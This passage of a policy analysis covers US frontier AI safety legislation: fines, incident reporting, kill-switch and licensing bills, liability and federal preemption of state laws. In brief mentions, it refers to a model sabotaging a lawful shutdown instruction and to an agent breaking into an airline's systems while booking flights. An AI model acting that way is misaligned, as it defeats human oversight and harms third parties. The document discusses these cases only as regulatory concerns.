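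Security is a more serious concern, since a thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards and use it freely. But evaluators rarely need a copy of the weights, because they can run their tests on the company's computers under the same controls as its staff. If 3,000 employees already have some access to a company's internal systems, ten evaluators add about 0.3% to the number of people a spy could recruit. The evaluators' reports may need more protection than this small increase suggests, because a detailed account of how to break a model's safeguards would be useful to an attacker. This is a good reason to give the full report to the regulator and only a summary to the public.

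The shortage of qualified people is the hardest objection to answer. There are few specialists, and many already work for developers. Rules on independence exclude others, such as former employees who still own shares in the company. The Accord, Illinois's law, AB 1 and the federal bills could also all draw on the same specialists. The Accord's signatories had to hire an auditor within four weeks of agreeing on the deadline, which left little time to find a good one.

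The numbers are small, though. If ten developers each needed eight embedded evaluators, the state would have to hire 80 people. At $400,000 each, the invented figure used earlier for a specialist at CAISI, they would cost $32 million a year, or $3.2 million per developer. That is about 3% of research spending for a company just above AB 1's $100 million threshold, and 0.3% for one that spends $1 billion. The pay would probably attract some people from universities and the developers' own safety teams, although hiring from those teams could weaken the companies' internal checks.

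A legislature could also phase in the checks according to the skills they need. An experienced auditor with some technical help can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether managers saw the results. Judging whether those tests were any good is harder, and only that work has to wait for more specialists. The state could assign the few specialists it has now to the most capable models first.

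## Penalties, liability and the power to stop a model

Suppose an auditor in Illinois finds in 2028 that a developer skipped the biological-weapon test it had promised to run. The auditor can report this but cannot punish the company. A prosecutor could seek a fine, and people the model later harmed could sue for damages. Under several of the federal proposals, an official could also order the developer to withdraw the model before it harmed anyone.

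A prosecutor only has to show that the company broke the law, even if no harm followed. A victim in an ordinary negligence case has to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Causation could be hard to prove if the attacker also used two other models and a textbook. An official who wants to stop a model needs evidence about harm that has not happened yet, unless the law makes the developer prove that the model is safe.

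| Tool | What someone has to prove | Who has to prove it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | The developer broke the law | Usually an attorney general | Usually a court |
| Damages for negligence | Carelessness caused the harm | The person harmed | A court |
| Emergency order | The model poses a severe danger soon | A government official | The official, then usually a court |
| Refusal of a licence | The model is safe enough to release | The developer | The regulator, then usually a court |

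### The size of the fines

California's SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. New York's RAISE Act has the same cap for a first violation but allows up to $3 million for each later one, according to Gluck. The version New York's legislature first passed would have allowed $10 million and $30 million, respectively. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general framework as the other two laws, including on enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

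Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission imposes the fine itself, and the company can challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice. California's failed SB 1047 would have based fines on the cost of the computing power used to train the model rather than on the company's turnover. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of that cost, and 30% for a later violation.

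| Law or bill | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | $1 million per violation per day |

### When a $1 million cap deters a large company

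A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the authorities detect and punish a breach, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

Take an invented developer with revenue of $20 billion a year. By skipping the biological-weapon test, it can release its model six weeks earlier and make an extra $80 million. If the chance of punishment is 25%, the expected fine under a $1 million cap is

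0.25 × $1 million = $250,000

so skipping the test is hugely profitable. It would be profitable even if the company were certain to get caught. The same cap does work against smaller temptations. If publishing a transparency report late would save the developer $100,000 in staff time, an expected fine of $250,000 is enough to deter it. A cap of this size suits a law that mostly requires documents, but it is far too low to make a developer run an expensive test or delay a release.

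An EU fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for this developer, and the expected fine would be $150 million, which exceeds the gain. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The expected fine would reach $80 million only if the developer expected the violation to last more than 320 days.

Defenders of the state laws could reply that the company will break the rule more than once. New York's higher fine for repeat violations helps a little, although $3 million is still small next to $80 million. How a court counts violations could matter more. SB 53 does not specify whether a skipped test is one violation or many. If a prosecutor persuaded a court to count 50 skipped test sessions separately, the maximum fine would rise to $50 million, but at a 25% chance of punishment the expected fine would be only $12.5 million. New York's Attorney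 General can also ask for an injunction, a court order to comply. A company that defies one is in contempt of court, which is much more serious than another capped fine.

The better reply is that a fine brings publicity. If exposing a skipped weapons test cost the developer $1 billion in lost contracts, the expected loss would be about $250 million, and the company would run the test. A finding that it broke the law could also help victims prove carelessness in a later lawsuit. On this view, the state mainly needs to find the breach and prove it in public, and the size of the fine hardly matters. That seems plausible for a developer that sells to banks and hospitals, but less so for one whose customers mostly care about price, or for a breach too technical for most customers to understand.

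All of these replies depend on p, the chance of detection. SB 53 raises it by protecting employees who work on safety incidents if they tell the state about violations or serious dangers. The company must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Gluck notes that the RAISE Act has no such protections, so New York may find it harder to learn about a breach, even though its fines are larger.

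### How incident reports feed enforcement

Requiring developers to report their own accidents can also raise the chance of detection. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Both laws cut the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Federal drafters shortened their deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post.

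When the deadline starts to run matters as much as its length. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company may be able to postpone discovery by investigating slowly. In New York, it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. A prosecutor there could use an engineer's worried email to show when the 72 hours began.

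The definition of an incident can make the reporting deadline irrelevant. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, unauthorised access to the weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer would not have to report the theft. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the theft itself is an incident. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, when the government might still be able to trace the thief.

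A report gives officials a date, an account of what went wrong and a reason to ask for more. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could respond by ordering a new outside assessment of a very large developer, and the Commerce Secretary could consider an emergency order. A missing report also helps a prosecutor, because proving that a company missed a deadline is much easier than proving that its safeguards were inadequate.

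The FRONTIER Act sensibly lets developers amend a report later, since they may object that nobody understands a complicated failure after three days. It is harder to give them a reason to report honestly. A $1 million fine for keeping quiet would do little to deter a developer that expects an honest report to lead to a long shutdown, so the fine for hiding an incident probably needs to be much larger than the fine for most other breaches.

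### Shutdown switches, licences and blocking orders

SB 1047 would have required developers, before they began training a model, to have the ability to shut it down. The duty covered the training run, the model and the modified versions under the developer's control. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that this "kill switch" would harm open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that might disappear. By then legislators had limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled, which answered much of the objection but meant that a shutdown would not have stopped downloaded copies.

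The shutdown clause seems to have disappeared because the rest of SB 1047's mandates did, rather than because anyone showed that it was unworkable. After the veto, the governor's expert report emphasised transparency, and Senator Scott Wiener built SB 53 around that approach. A law that requires developers to publish their own safety plans has no obvious place for a shutdown switch. New York and Illinois then followed California.

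The idea came back in July 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Such an order would be useless if the developer had no way to carry it out. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Developers would have 15 days to report incidents, including a model's sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction.

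The MONITOR Act would instead keep an advanced model off the market until a regulator approved it. Hashim and colleagues say this would put the Trump administration's current approach into law. The Center for American Progress recounts, for example, that in summer 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that Axios later reported the administration had given it "the green light" for a broad release. A licensing statute would at least give a company in that position a published test to meet and a decision it could challenge.

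Under a licensing law, a regulator that is short of staff delays every release. Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, by contrast, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this check binds developers only as far as CAISI can keep up. American chemicals law had a similar weakness until 2016. A company could generally start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency did not act within 90 days. Congress then required the agency to make a decision first.

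The other proposals leave models on the market unless an official steps in. The SAFE AI draft would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model that poses a "serious and immediate danger", according to the office of its sponsor, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating another bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and let companies challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would get.

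The Senate draft would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products "with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks". Because this wording concerns the developer's aim, a company with good intentions and a dangerous model could argue that it had complied. The blocking power would have to cover the cases the duty missed.

### What "imminent" means, and who has to prove it

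The July FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's text, which Representative Lori Trahan published on her official website, defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the Secretary could restrict a model even if a disaster is not about to happen.

Suppose evaluators find in March that a model can guide a novice through the five months of work needed to grow a dangerous pathogen, but nobody knows of anyone who is trying. Under the FRONTIER definition, the risk already exists in March, so the Secretary could act then. If a court required the attack itself to be close, the government would have to wait until August, and it would probably not know that August was the deadline.

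Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would decide whether to halt a model, and could do so only if there were an imminent threat of deaths or damage (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). A court could well read that requirement narrowly. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

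The burden of proof can be just as decisive, because an inconclusive test counts against whoever has to prove the point. The law can also require more or less certainty. Imagine that an emergency order would take the developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue off the market for 45 days. If its lost revenue, about $2.5 billion, were the whole cost of the order, and the disaster would cost $50 billion, then stopping the model is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster exceeds

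$2.5 billion / $50 billion = 5%

If the law let officials act only when disaster was more likely than not, they would have to leave the model running whenever the probability was between 5% and 50%. The figures are invented, and lost revenue is a crude measure of what society loses. But for severe harms, officials should need much less evidence to justify a short pause than a court would need to award damages.

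The FRONTIER Act follows this logic by making an order easy to start and harder to continue. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before completing a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if there is no time.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. If the developer applies on the last day, the decision is due by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, and the Secretary can issue a final order only with written findings and while the provisional order is still in effect. In the slowest case, the Secretary has five days after the decision to complete the findings and issue the final order. If the Secretary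 misses that deadline, the model can return to the market, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings.

Courts generally could not review the provisional order until the final one replaced it. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The government would therefore have considerable power for six weeks, which an administration could abuse to punish a company it disliked. The hearing, the expiry dates and a duty to notify Congress within three days would limit that danger but not remove it. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If they used another law for that purpose, such as export controls, the developer could ask a court to lift the restriction.

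The Bureau of AI observes that the California and federal proposals all assume that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a licensed evaluator that found one would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Violating the resulting order would carry penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and people who wilfully broke it could face up to ten years in prison.

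### Liability for users and modified models

In the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* (2025), Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold argue that liability is well suited to uncertainty. A legislature that cannot specify the right safeguards can make developers pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to find the safeguards themselves. Weil and Arnold oppose "safe harbors", which protect a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions, because they see these protections as risky while so much is unknown.

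Senator Cynthia Lummis took the other side in her RISE Act of 2025, which offered AI developers a conditional shield from liability if they disclosed information about training and model specifications (VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025)). The shield would give companies a strong reason to disclose, but a developer could accurately describe a dangerous model and then have less reason to make it safer. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft that would instead make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

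Liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay, however the law is worded. A developer worth $5 billion cannot pay for $50 billion of damage, so the last $45 billion gives it no extra reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer has to consider a claim before it happens, but few insurers would cover the whole amount. Weil and Arnold see insurance as a complement to clear liability, not a replacement for it.

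The hardest disputes concern harm that another person helped to cause. If someone uses a model to plan a poisoning, the developer can argue that the poisoner is responsible, just as a carmaker is not liable when a bank robber escapes in one of its cars. Courts often accept this argument, but less readily when the crime was foreseeable and the company could have prevented it cheaply. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests and close the accounts that send them.

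Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a user asks an agent to find cheap flights and the agent breaks into an airline's computers, the airline could sue the developer. This seems fair, since neither the airline nor the user could have done much to prevent the break-in. The case is different when a user deliberately asks for an attack, because the model then does what the user intended, so the final text will need to specify whose intention counts.

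A company that releases open weights cannot close a user's account or recall the model, even after someone has trained the safeguards away. Critics therefore argue that making developers liable for modified versions would end open-weight release. They say that no developer could predict what thousands of strangers might do with its model, and that one lawsuit could bankrupt the company. Researchers, small businesses and countries without large AI companies would then lose access to models they can inspect and run themselves.

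Supporters reply that the developer should bear the risk of open release because it makes that decision, the only one that nobody can reverse. In an invented example, if there were a 1 in 100,000 chance that modified copies of a weak model would cause $10 billion of damage, the expected liability would be $100,000, which many developers could accept. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected liability would be $100 million, and few would release the model. On these figures, liability would end open release only for dangerous models.

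In practice it would probably go somewhat further, because nobody can estimate such probabilities well and a small company might not survive even a lawsuit it won. A legislature could reduce that effect by limiting liability to foreseeable changes, such as the removal of safeguards, and to harms that the model made substantially easier. Someone who spent heavily to teach the model a new dangerous skill would then be responsible for the result. This compromise would still discourage open release of the most capable models, and a legislature that adopts it should acknowledge that.

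Emergency orders cannot stop everyone from using a model whose weights are already public. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an order would normally cover fine-tuned copies and later models trained largely on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. Someone outside these groups who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. For open-weight models, a power to stop a release is therefore much more useful before the weights are public than after.

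The July FRONTIER Act would protect the licensed evaluators who approve a release from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim proved wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding test. Without some protection, few organisations would take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection would also cover ordinary carelessness, so an evaluator that missed an obvious danger might owe the victims nothing, even if it lost its licence.

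## Whether federal law overrides state law

If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, California could lose the power to enforce much of SB 53. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute displaces any state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption. It can happen even if Congress never mentions the states, because a court will set aside a state rule if a company can't obey both laws or if the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Such disputes can take years, so drafters often write an explicit clause. It can take several forms:

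- **A floor** sets a national minimum and lets states require more. Federal medical-privacy law works this way.
- **A ceiling** stops states from going further than federal law. Since 1967 states have generally been unable to set their own emission limits for new cars, although California can apply for a waiver.
- **A freeze** stops states from regulating a subject for a fixed period, whether or not any federal rule takes the place of theirs.
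- **A carve-out** exempts some kinds of state law, such as child-safety rules, from a ceiling or a freeze.

### The moratorium and the executive order

Supporters of a federal override first tried to freeze state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill covered laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The freeze would have covered a law on hiring software as well as one on biological weapons, and the bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them. Senators discussed a five-year compromise, then voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the freeze.

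President Trump tried to get part of the same result without Congress. An executive order cannot override a state statute, so his order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked the president's advisers to draft a bill that would preempt state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

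To win in court, the federal government has to show that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with an existing federal law. Congress had passed no frontier safety law that a state law could conflict with. The constitutional argument had also become harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The order evidently didn't deter every state, since New York's governor approved the RAISE Act eight days later and Illinois passed its own law the next summer.

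### How one phrase decides which laws survive

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* of June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) combines an override of state law with federal safety duties. No state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft defines "development" as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could keep laws that apply to everyone, rules for models already in use, and common-law remedies such as negligence suits. The override would lapse after three years.

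The office of Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, listed the state laws it expected the draft to preempt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the list included a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking. The office described the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" instead, because state attorneys general could enforce the new federal duties. But the draft doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

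The wording is more open to argument than that list suggests. SB 53's safety framework covers how a developer assesses a model before release, so it looks like regulation of development. A report about an accident with a model already on sale looks more like regulation of deployment, and California could argue that this duty survives. Whole laws are in dispute too. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* argued that laws like Illinois's would not be overridden, while Trahan's office said they would. The Future of Privacy Forum expects similar disputes over chatbot laws. A state could probably still regulate how companies offer chatbots to the public, but it might not be able to require changes to how they train them.

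The July FRONTIER Act replaced the word "development" with three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Under the bill text on Trahan's official website, states may not adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. "New" could mean that the obligation came after the federal act, which would leave SB 53 in force. It could also mean that the obligation goes beyond the federal ones, so that California could enforce only what Congress already requires. The second reading seems likelier because the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) also supports it, reporting that the sponsors' summary presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork. Adding a phrase such as "whether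 enacted before or after this Act" would have settled the question.

On that reading, the two clauses would treat existing and proposed state rules quite differently:

| State rule | June draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's safety frameworks | Probably falls | Falls where it goes beyond federal law |
| Illinois's yearly outside audits | Probably falls | Falls where it goes beyond federal law |
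| AB 1's embedded evaluators | Falls for work before release | Falls |
| AB 1's emergency orders to stop training | Falls | Probably survives |
| SB 27's cap on computing power for research | Falls | Probably survives |
| A law protecting children who use chatbots | Survives, unless it dictates how to train the model | Survives |
| A negligence lawsuit | Survives | Probably survives |

The July clause would, oddly, displace disclosure rules, the mildest kind of state law, while leaving room for California to cap research or order a company to stop training. The drafters probably wrote their list to match the laws that states had passed by then, months before Senator Becker introduced SB 27. A developer could still argue that a research cap obstructs the federal scheme, and a judge might agree. But a drafter who wants to stop states from capping research should say so in the statute.

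The federal proposals of November and December 2026, starting with the revised FRONTIER Act, switch to a federal minimum, or floor, that leaves stronger state laws in place. A floor also needs careful drafting, because it can be hard to judge which law is stronger. For example, federal law might require a report within 72 hours of any theft of model weights, while a state requires one within 24 hours but counts a theft only if somebody is hurt. The state law then has a stricter deadline but a narrower definition. If the federal statute calls for comparing the laws duty by duty, the developer obeys both. If it calls for comparing them as a whole, a judge has to decide whether the shorter deadline matters more than the broader definition.

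### How different the state laws are

State laws on frontier AI safety do not yet conflict much, though the usual argument for a federal override is that companies cannot cope with a patchwork of conflicting laws. California, New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds, and all three require a published framework. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York and Illinois both require incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and both make large developers keep current ownership details on file with a state agency. Illinois also requires audits.

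These duties don't contradict each other. A developer could meet all of them by writing one framework, reporting every incident within 72 hours, hiring an auditor for Illinois and filling in the forms. CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed, while the bills that became law stayed close to what companies were already doing.

The supporters' case is stronger when it rests on future state laws. Suppose that complying with each state's law costs a developer $3 million a year, an invented figure. Three states' laws would cost $9 million, or 1.8% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Fifty different laws would cost $150 million, or 30%. The states are unlikely to write fifty different laws, but California's latest bills already depart from the common pattern. AB 1 would lower the compute threshold to a tenth of the current one, and SB 27, according to Newsweek,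 would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power among research, customers and reducing risk.

### The case for a federal override

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal AI law is worth having only if it preempts state law, because experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the argument that consistent national standards better support innovation, but raises the question of whether an override would leave states enough room to deal with other AI problems.

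National security is a stronger reason for federal law to override state law than compliance costs are. Only the federal government has the classified knowledge needed to judge how much a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and it negotiates with other countries. A state that halted a model could unknowingly interrupt work that the military depends on.

The other serious argument is about who gets to decide. If California caps research at companies based there, it slows products that people in Ohio use, and Ohioans can't vote against California's legislators. This is a good argument against letting one state set the pace of AI research for the whole country. It is much weaker against a disclosure law, because people in Ohio can also read a published safety framework and lose very little if a company has to write one.

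### The case for leaving states free

Congress has not passed a frontier safety law, but three states have. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. He described state lawmakers as a backstop who had acted on technology while Congress stalled.

State laws also give Congress something to copy. The June draft took most of its structure from California, New York and Illinois, and its sponsors would have had much less to draw on if the 2025 freeze had passed. Illinois's compulsory audits would give the first real evidence on whether company-hired auditors find problems, but they don't begin until 2028, so a federal law that displaced them in 2027 would prevent that test.

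An override does the most damage when the federal replacement is weak. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by Roll Call, said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The June draft fell short of this on incident deadlines, because it would have replaced the 72 hours in New York and Illinois with 15 days. It met the test on auditing, because it would have licensed the auditors and made them judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, which Illinois does not require. It also met the test in its definition of an incident, which didn't require anyone to get hurt. A safety advocate could therefore reasonably support an override in one area and oppose it in another, but that is hard to do when a bill displaces everything with a single phrase.

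### Why the two sides trade over preemption

Only Congress can give companies nationwide relief from state laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so they usually need support from both parties. Safety advocates can therefore ask for federal duties on companies in return for that relief. Every strict bill in California, even one that never passes, makes the relief more valuable to companies and strengthens the advocates' position.

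The June draft was a trade of this kind. LawAI describes it as a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Jay Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 freeze, accepted substantial safety duties, and Trahan, who wanted more oversight, accepted a three-year override. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. LawAI thinks that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

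Other proposals offer different terms for overriding state law. OpenAI's June blueprint called for "reverse federalism", which the Institute for Security and Technology explains as writing recent and pending state laws into a federal framework. Stan reports that the Senate negotiators' September draft would have overridden state AI laws in exchange for a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators still disagreed over how far to go on safety.

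The length of the override matters as much as the strength of the duties. Suppose a federal law would provide six units of protection every year, while state laws would provide four in the first year and one more each year after that, as legislatures learn. The federal law would provide more protection over three years (18 units to 15) but less over ten (60 to 85). An advocate who expects state laws to keep improving should therefore accept a short override much more readily than a permanent one. The June draft limited the override to three years, but the override in the July FRONTIER Act has no end date.

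A federal floor would protect the states' power but remove most of what companies hoped to gain from the bill. The bill's sponsors would then need either enough votes to pass it over the industry's objections or another benefit to offer companies, such as clear federal tests that states might choose to adopt.

### When nobody can update the federal law

Any safety law goes out of date, but normally a state can act if Congress doesn't. A federal law that overrides state law removes that option, so it needs a better way of staying current than a federal law that leaves state law in place.

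The July FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring the Under Secretary to review the rules on safety frameworks every year. However, the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds that determine who is covered. If efficiency gains let a later model match today's frontier models while staying below a threshold, no official could lower the threshold to cover it.

States couldn't fill the gap either, because the override applies to any "AI model", while the federal duties apply only to frontier models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the company's 2026 Claude models fall below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. If California lowered its threshold to cover such models, the July text would probably stop it from requiring a risk disclosure, even though federal law would require none. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on development but had less than $50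 million in revenue would also not count as a "large" developer, so federal law would not require a framework from it, and a state could not require one.

The July text could also create a gap of up to a year in which neither California's framework duty nor a federal one could be enforced. If Congress enacted the text on 1 March 2027, the override would apply immediately, but large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their federal frameworks.

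The June draft had a different weakness. Each section has its own expiry clause, so a later Congress could renew the override of state law and let the federal duties lapse. By default, the transparency duties, audits and override would all lapse after three years, and the states would get their powers back when the federal duties ended. Renewing only the override would bring back the freeze that senators rejected in 2025.

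Drafters could fix most of this by having federal law override a state rule only for models that federal law covers, and only while a federal requirement on the same subject is in force. American chemicals law has worked roughly like this since 2016. States can generally restrict a chemical until the Environmental Protection Agency takes it up, and many of their older restrictions stay in force even after that. A similar AI law would give companies a single set of rules wherever federal requirements existed, and the industry would have a reason to want the federal rules finished and kept up to date.

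## What companies, lawmakers and campaign groups want

Developers, investors, campaign groups and lawmakers want different things from an AI safety law. Whether Congress makes any override of state law conditional on working federal rules will depend partly on which of them ask for that condition and how well organised they are.

### Why small groups often win

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake usually organises better than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose that blocking a safety rule would save five developers $200 million each, and that keeping it would be worth about $3 to each of 330 million Americans. Each side then has about $1 billion at stake in total. If $20 million of lobbying could kill the rule, any one developer would gain even if it paid for all the lobbying itself.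 Hardly any citizen would spend an afternoon defending $3, especially since everyone benefits if the rule survives, whether or not they helped.

A few rich donors can get round this problem by funding a campaign on everyone's behalf, as they have in AI safety. But donors have their own views and investments, so their aims may differ somewhat from the public's.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. He found, for example, that American states in the early 1930s tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where trucks posed a greater threat to railways. This is the classic version of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

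A law that a company likes is not necessarily a captured one, since a maker of seat belts will support a seat-belt law. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- what the public interest required, in terms that somebody could dispute
- that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted
- that the industry intended this and did something that plausibly caused it.

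Their test also covers cases where an industry gets rules weakened or scrapped. Even the test's first step is difficult to apply to AI. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked policy experts what regulation should achieve and heard 14 different goals in 17 interviews.

### What companies and investors want

Large developers differ in what they will commit to. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He also promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said he would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no such promise.

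A developer that wants to slow down has a commercial reason to want a law. Its rivals may take its customers if it slows down alone, and companies that slow down together may break antitrust law. Four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had broken the law in this way. A statute that required every developer to slow down would largely solve both problems, so a company can support regulation out of self-interest even when the public needs that regulation.

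Investors in start-ups have more to lose from strict rules, because many of the companies they own have no legal department. According to Wei and colleagues, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz announced in 2023 that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, would oppose candidates who "aim to kill America's advanced technological future". The firm's founders later helped fund Leading the Future, the industry's main campaign network. Gage (2026) writes in *The AI factions* that this camp believes regulation entrenches the biggest companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws.

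Developers of open-weight models particularly oppose liability for what others do with modified copies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in a 2024 essay that open release keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. Meta also had a business reason for open release, since it earned most of its money from advertising and could afford to give its models away.

Chip makers sell to every developer, so they have little reason to favor one over another. But they stand to lose from limits on how much computing power companies use or where they may buy it. Nvidia called the January 2025 export rule "unprecedented and misguided". Cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft have more mixed interests because they rent out computing power and also develop models. A rule like SB 1047's duties on compute providers could affect both businesses.

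### What campaign groups want

Safety groups want binding rules against catastrophic risk, and some of their money comes from a company those rules would cover. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First campaign network, according to Gage. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, though Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supports many other safety groups. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. These ties don't make the groups' arguments wrong, but they are a good reason to check whether a proposed rule would cost Anthropic more than it already spends.

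Other groups care more about jobs, discrimination, children or electricity bills. Gage distinguishes the safety camp from "AI Populists", who think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. Teachers' unions and AI-industry employees fund Guardrails Alliance, one of the populists' campaign groups. The populists would consider a law that made models safe but left a few companies in charge a partial success at best.

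The letter that ARI and its allies sent to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026 shows what the two sides can agree on. Twenty organisations signed it, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for three things as a minimum:

- safety standards that the government sets and enforces
- compulsory independent evaluation before companies deploy models, internally or externally
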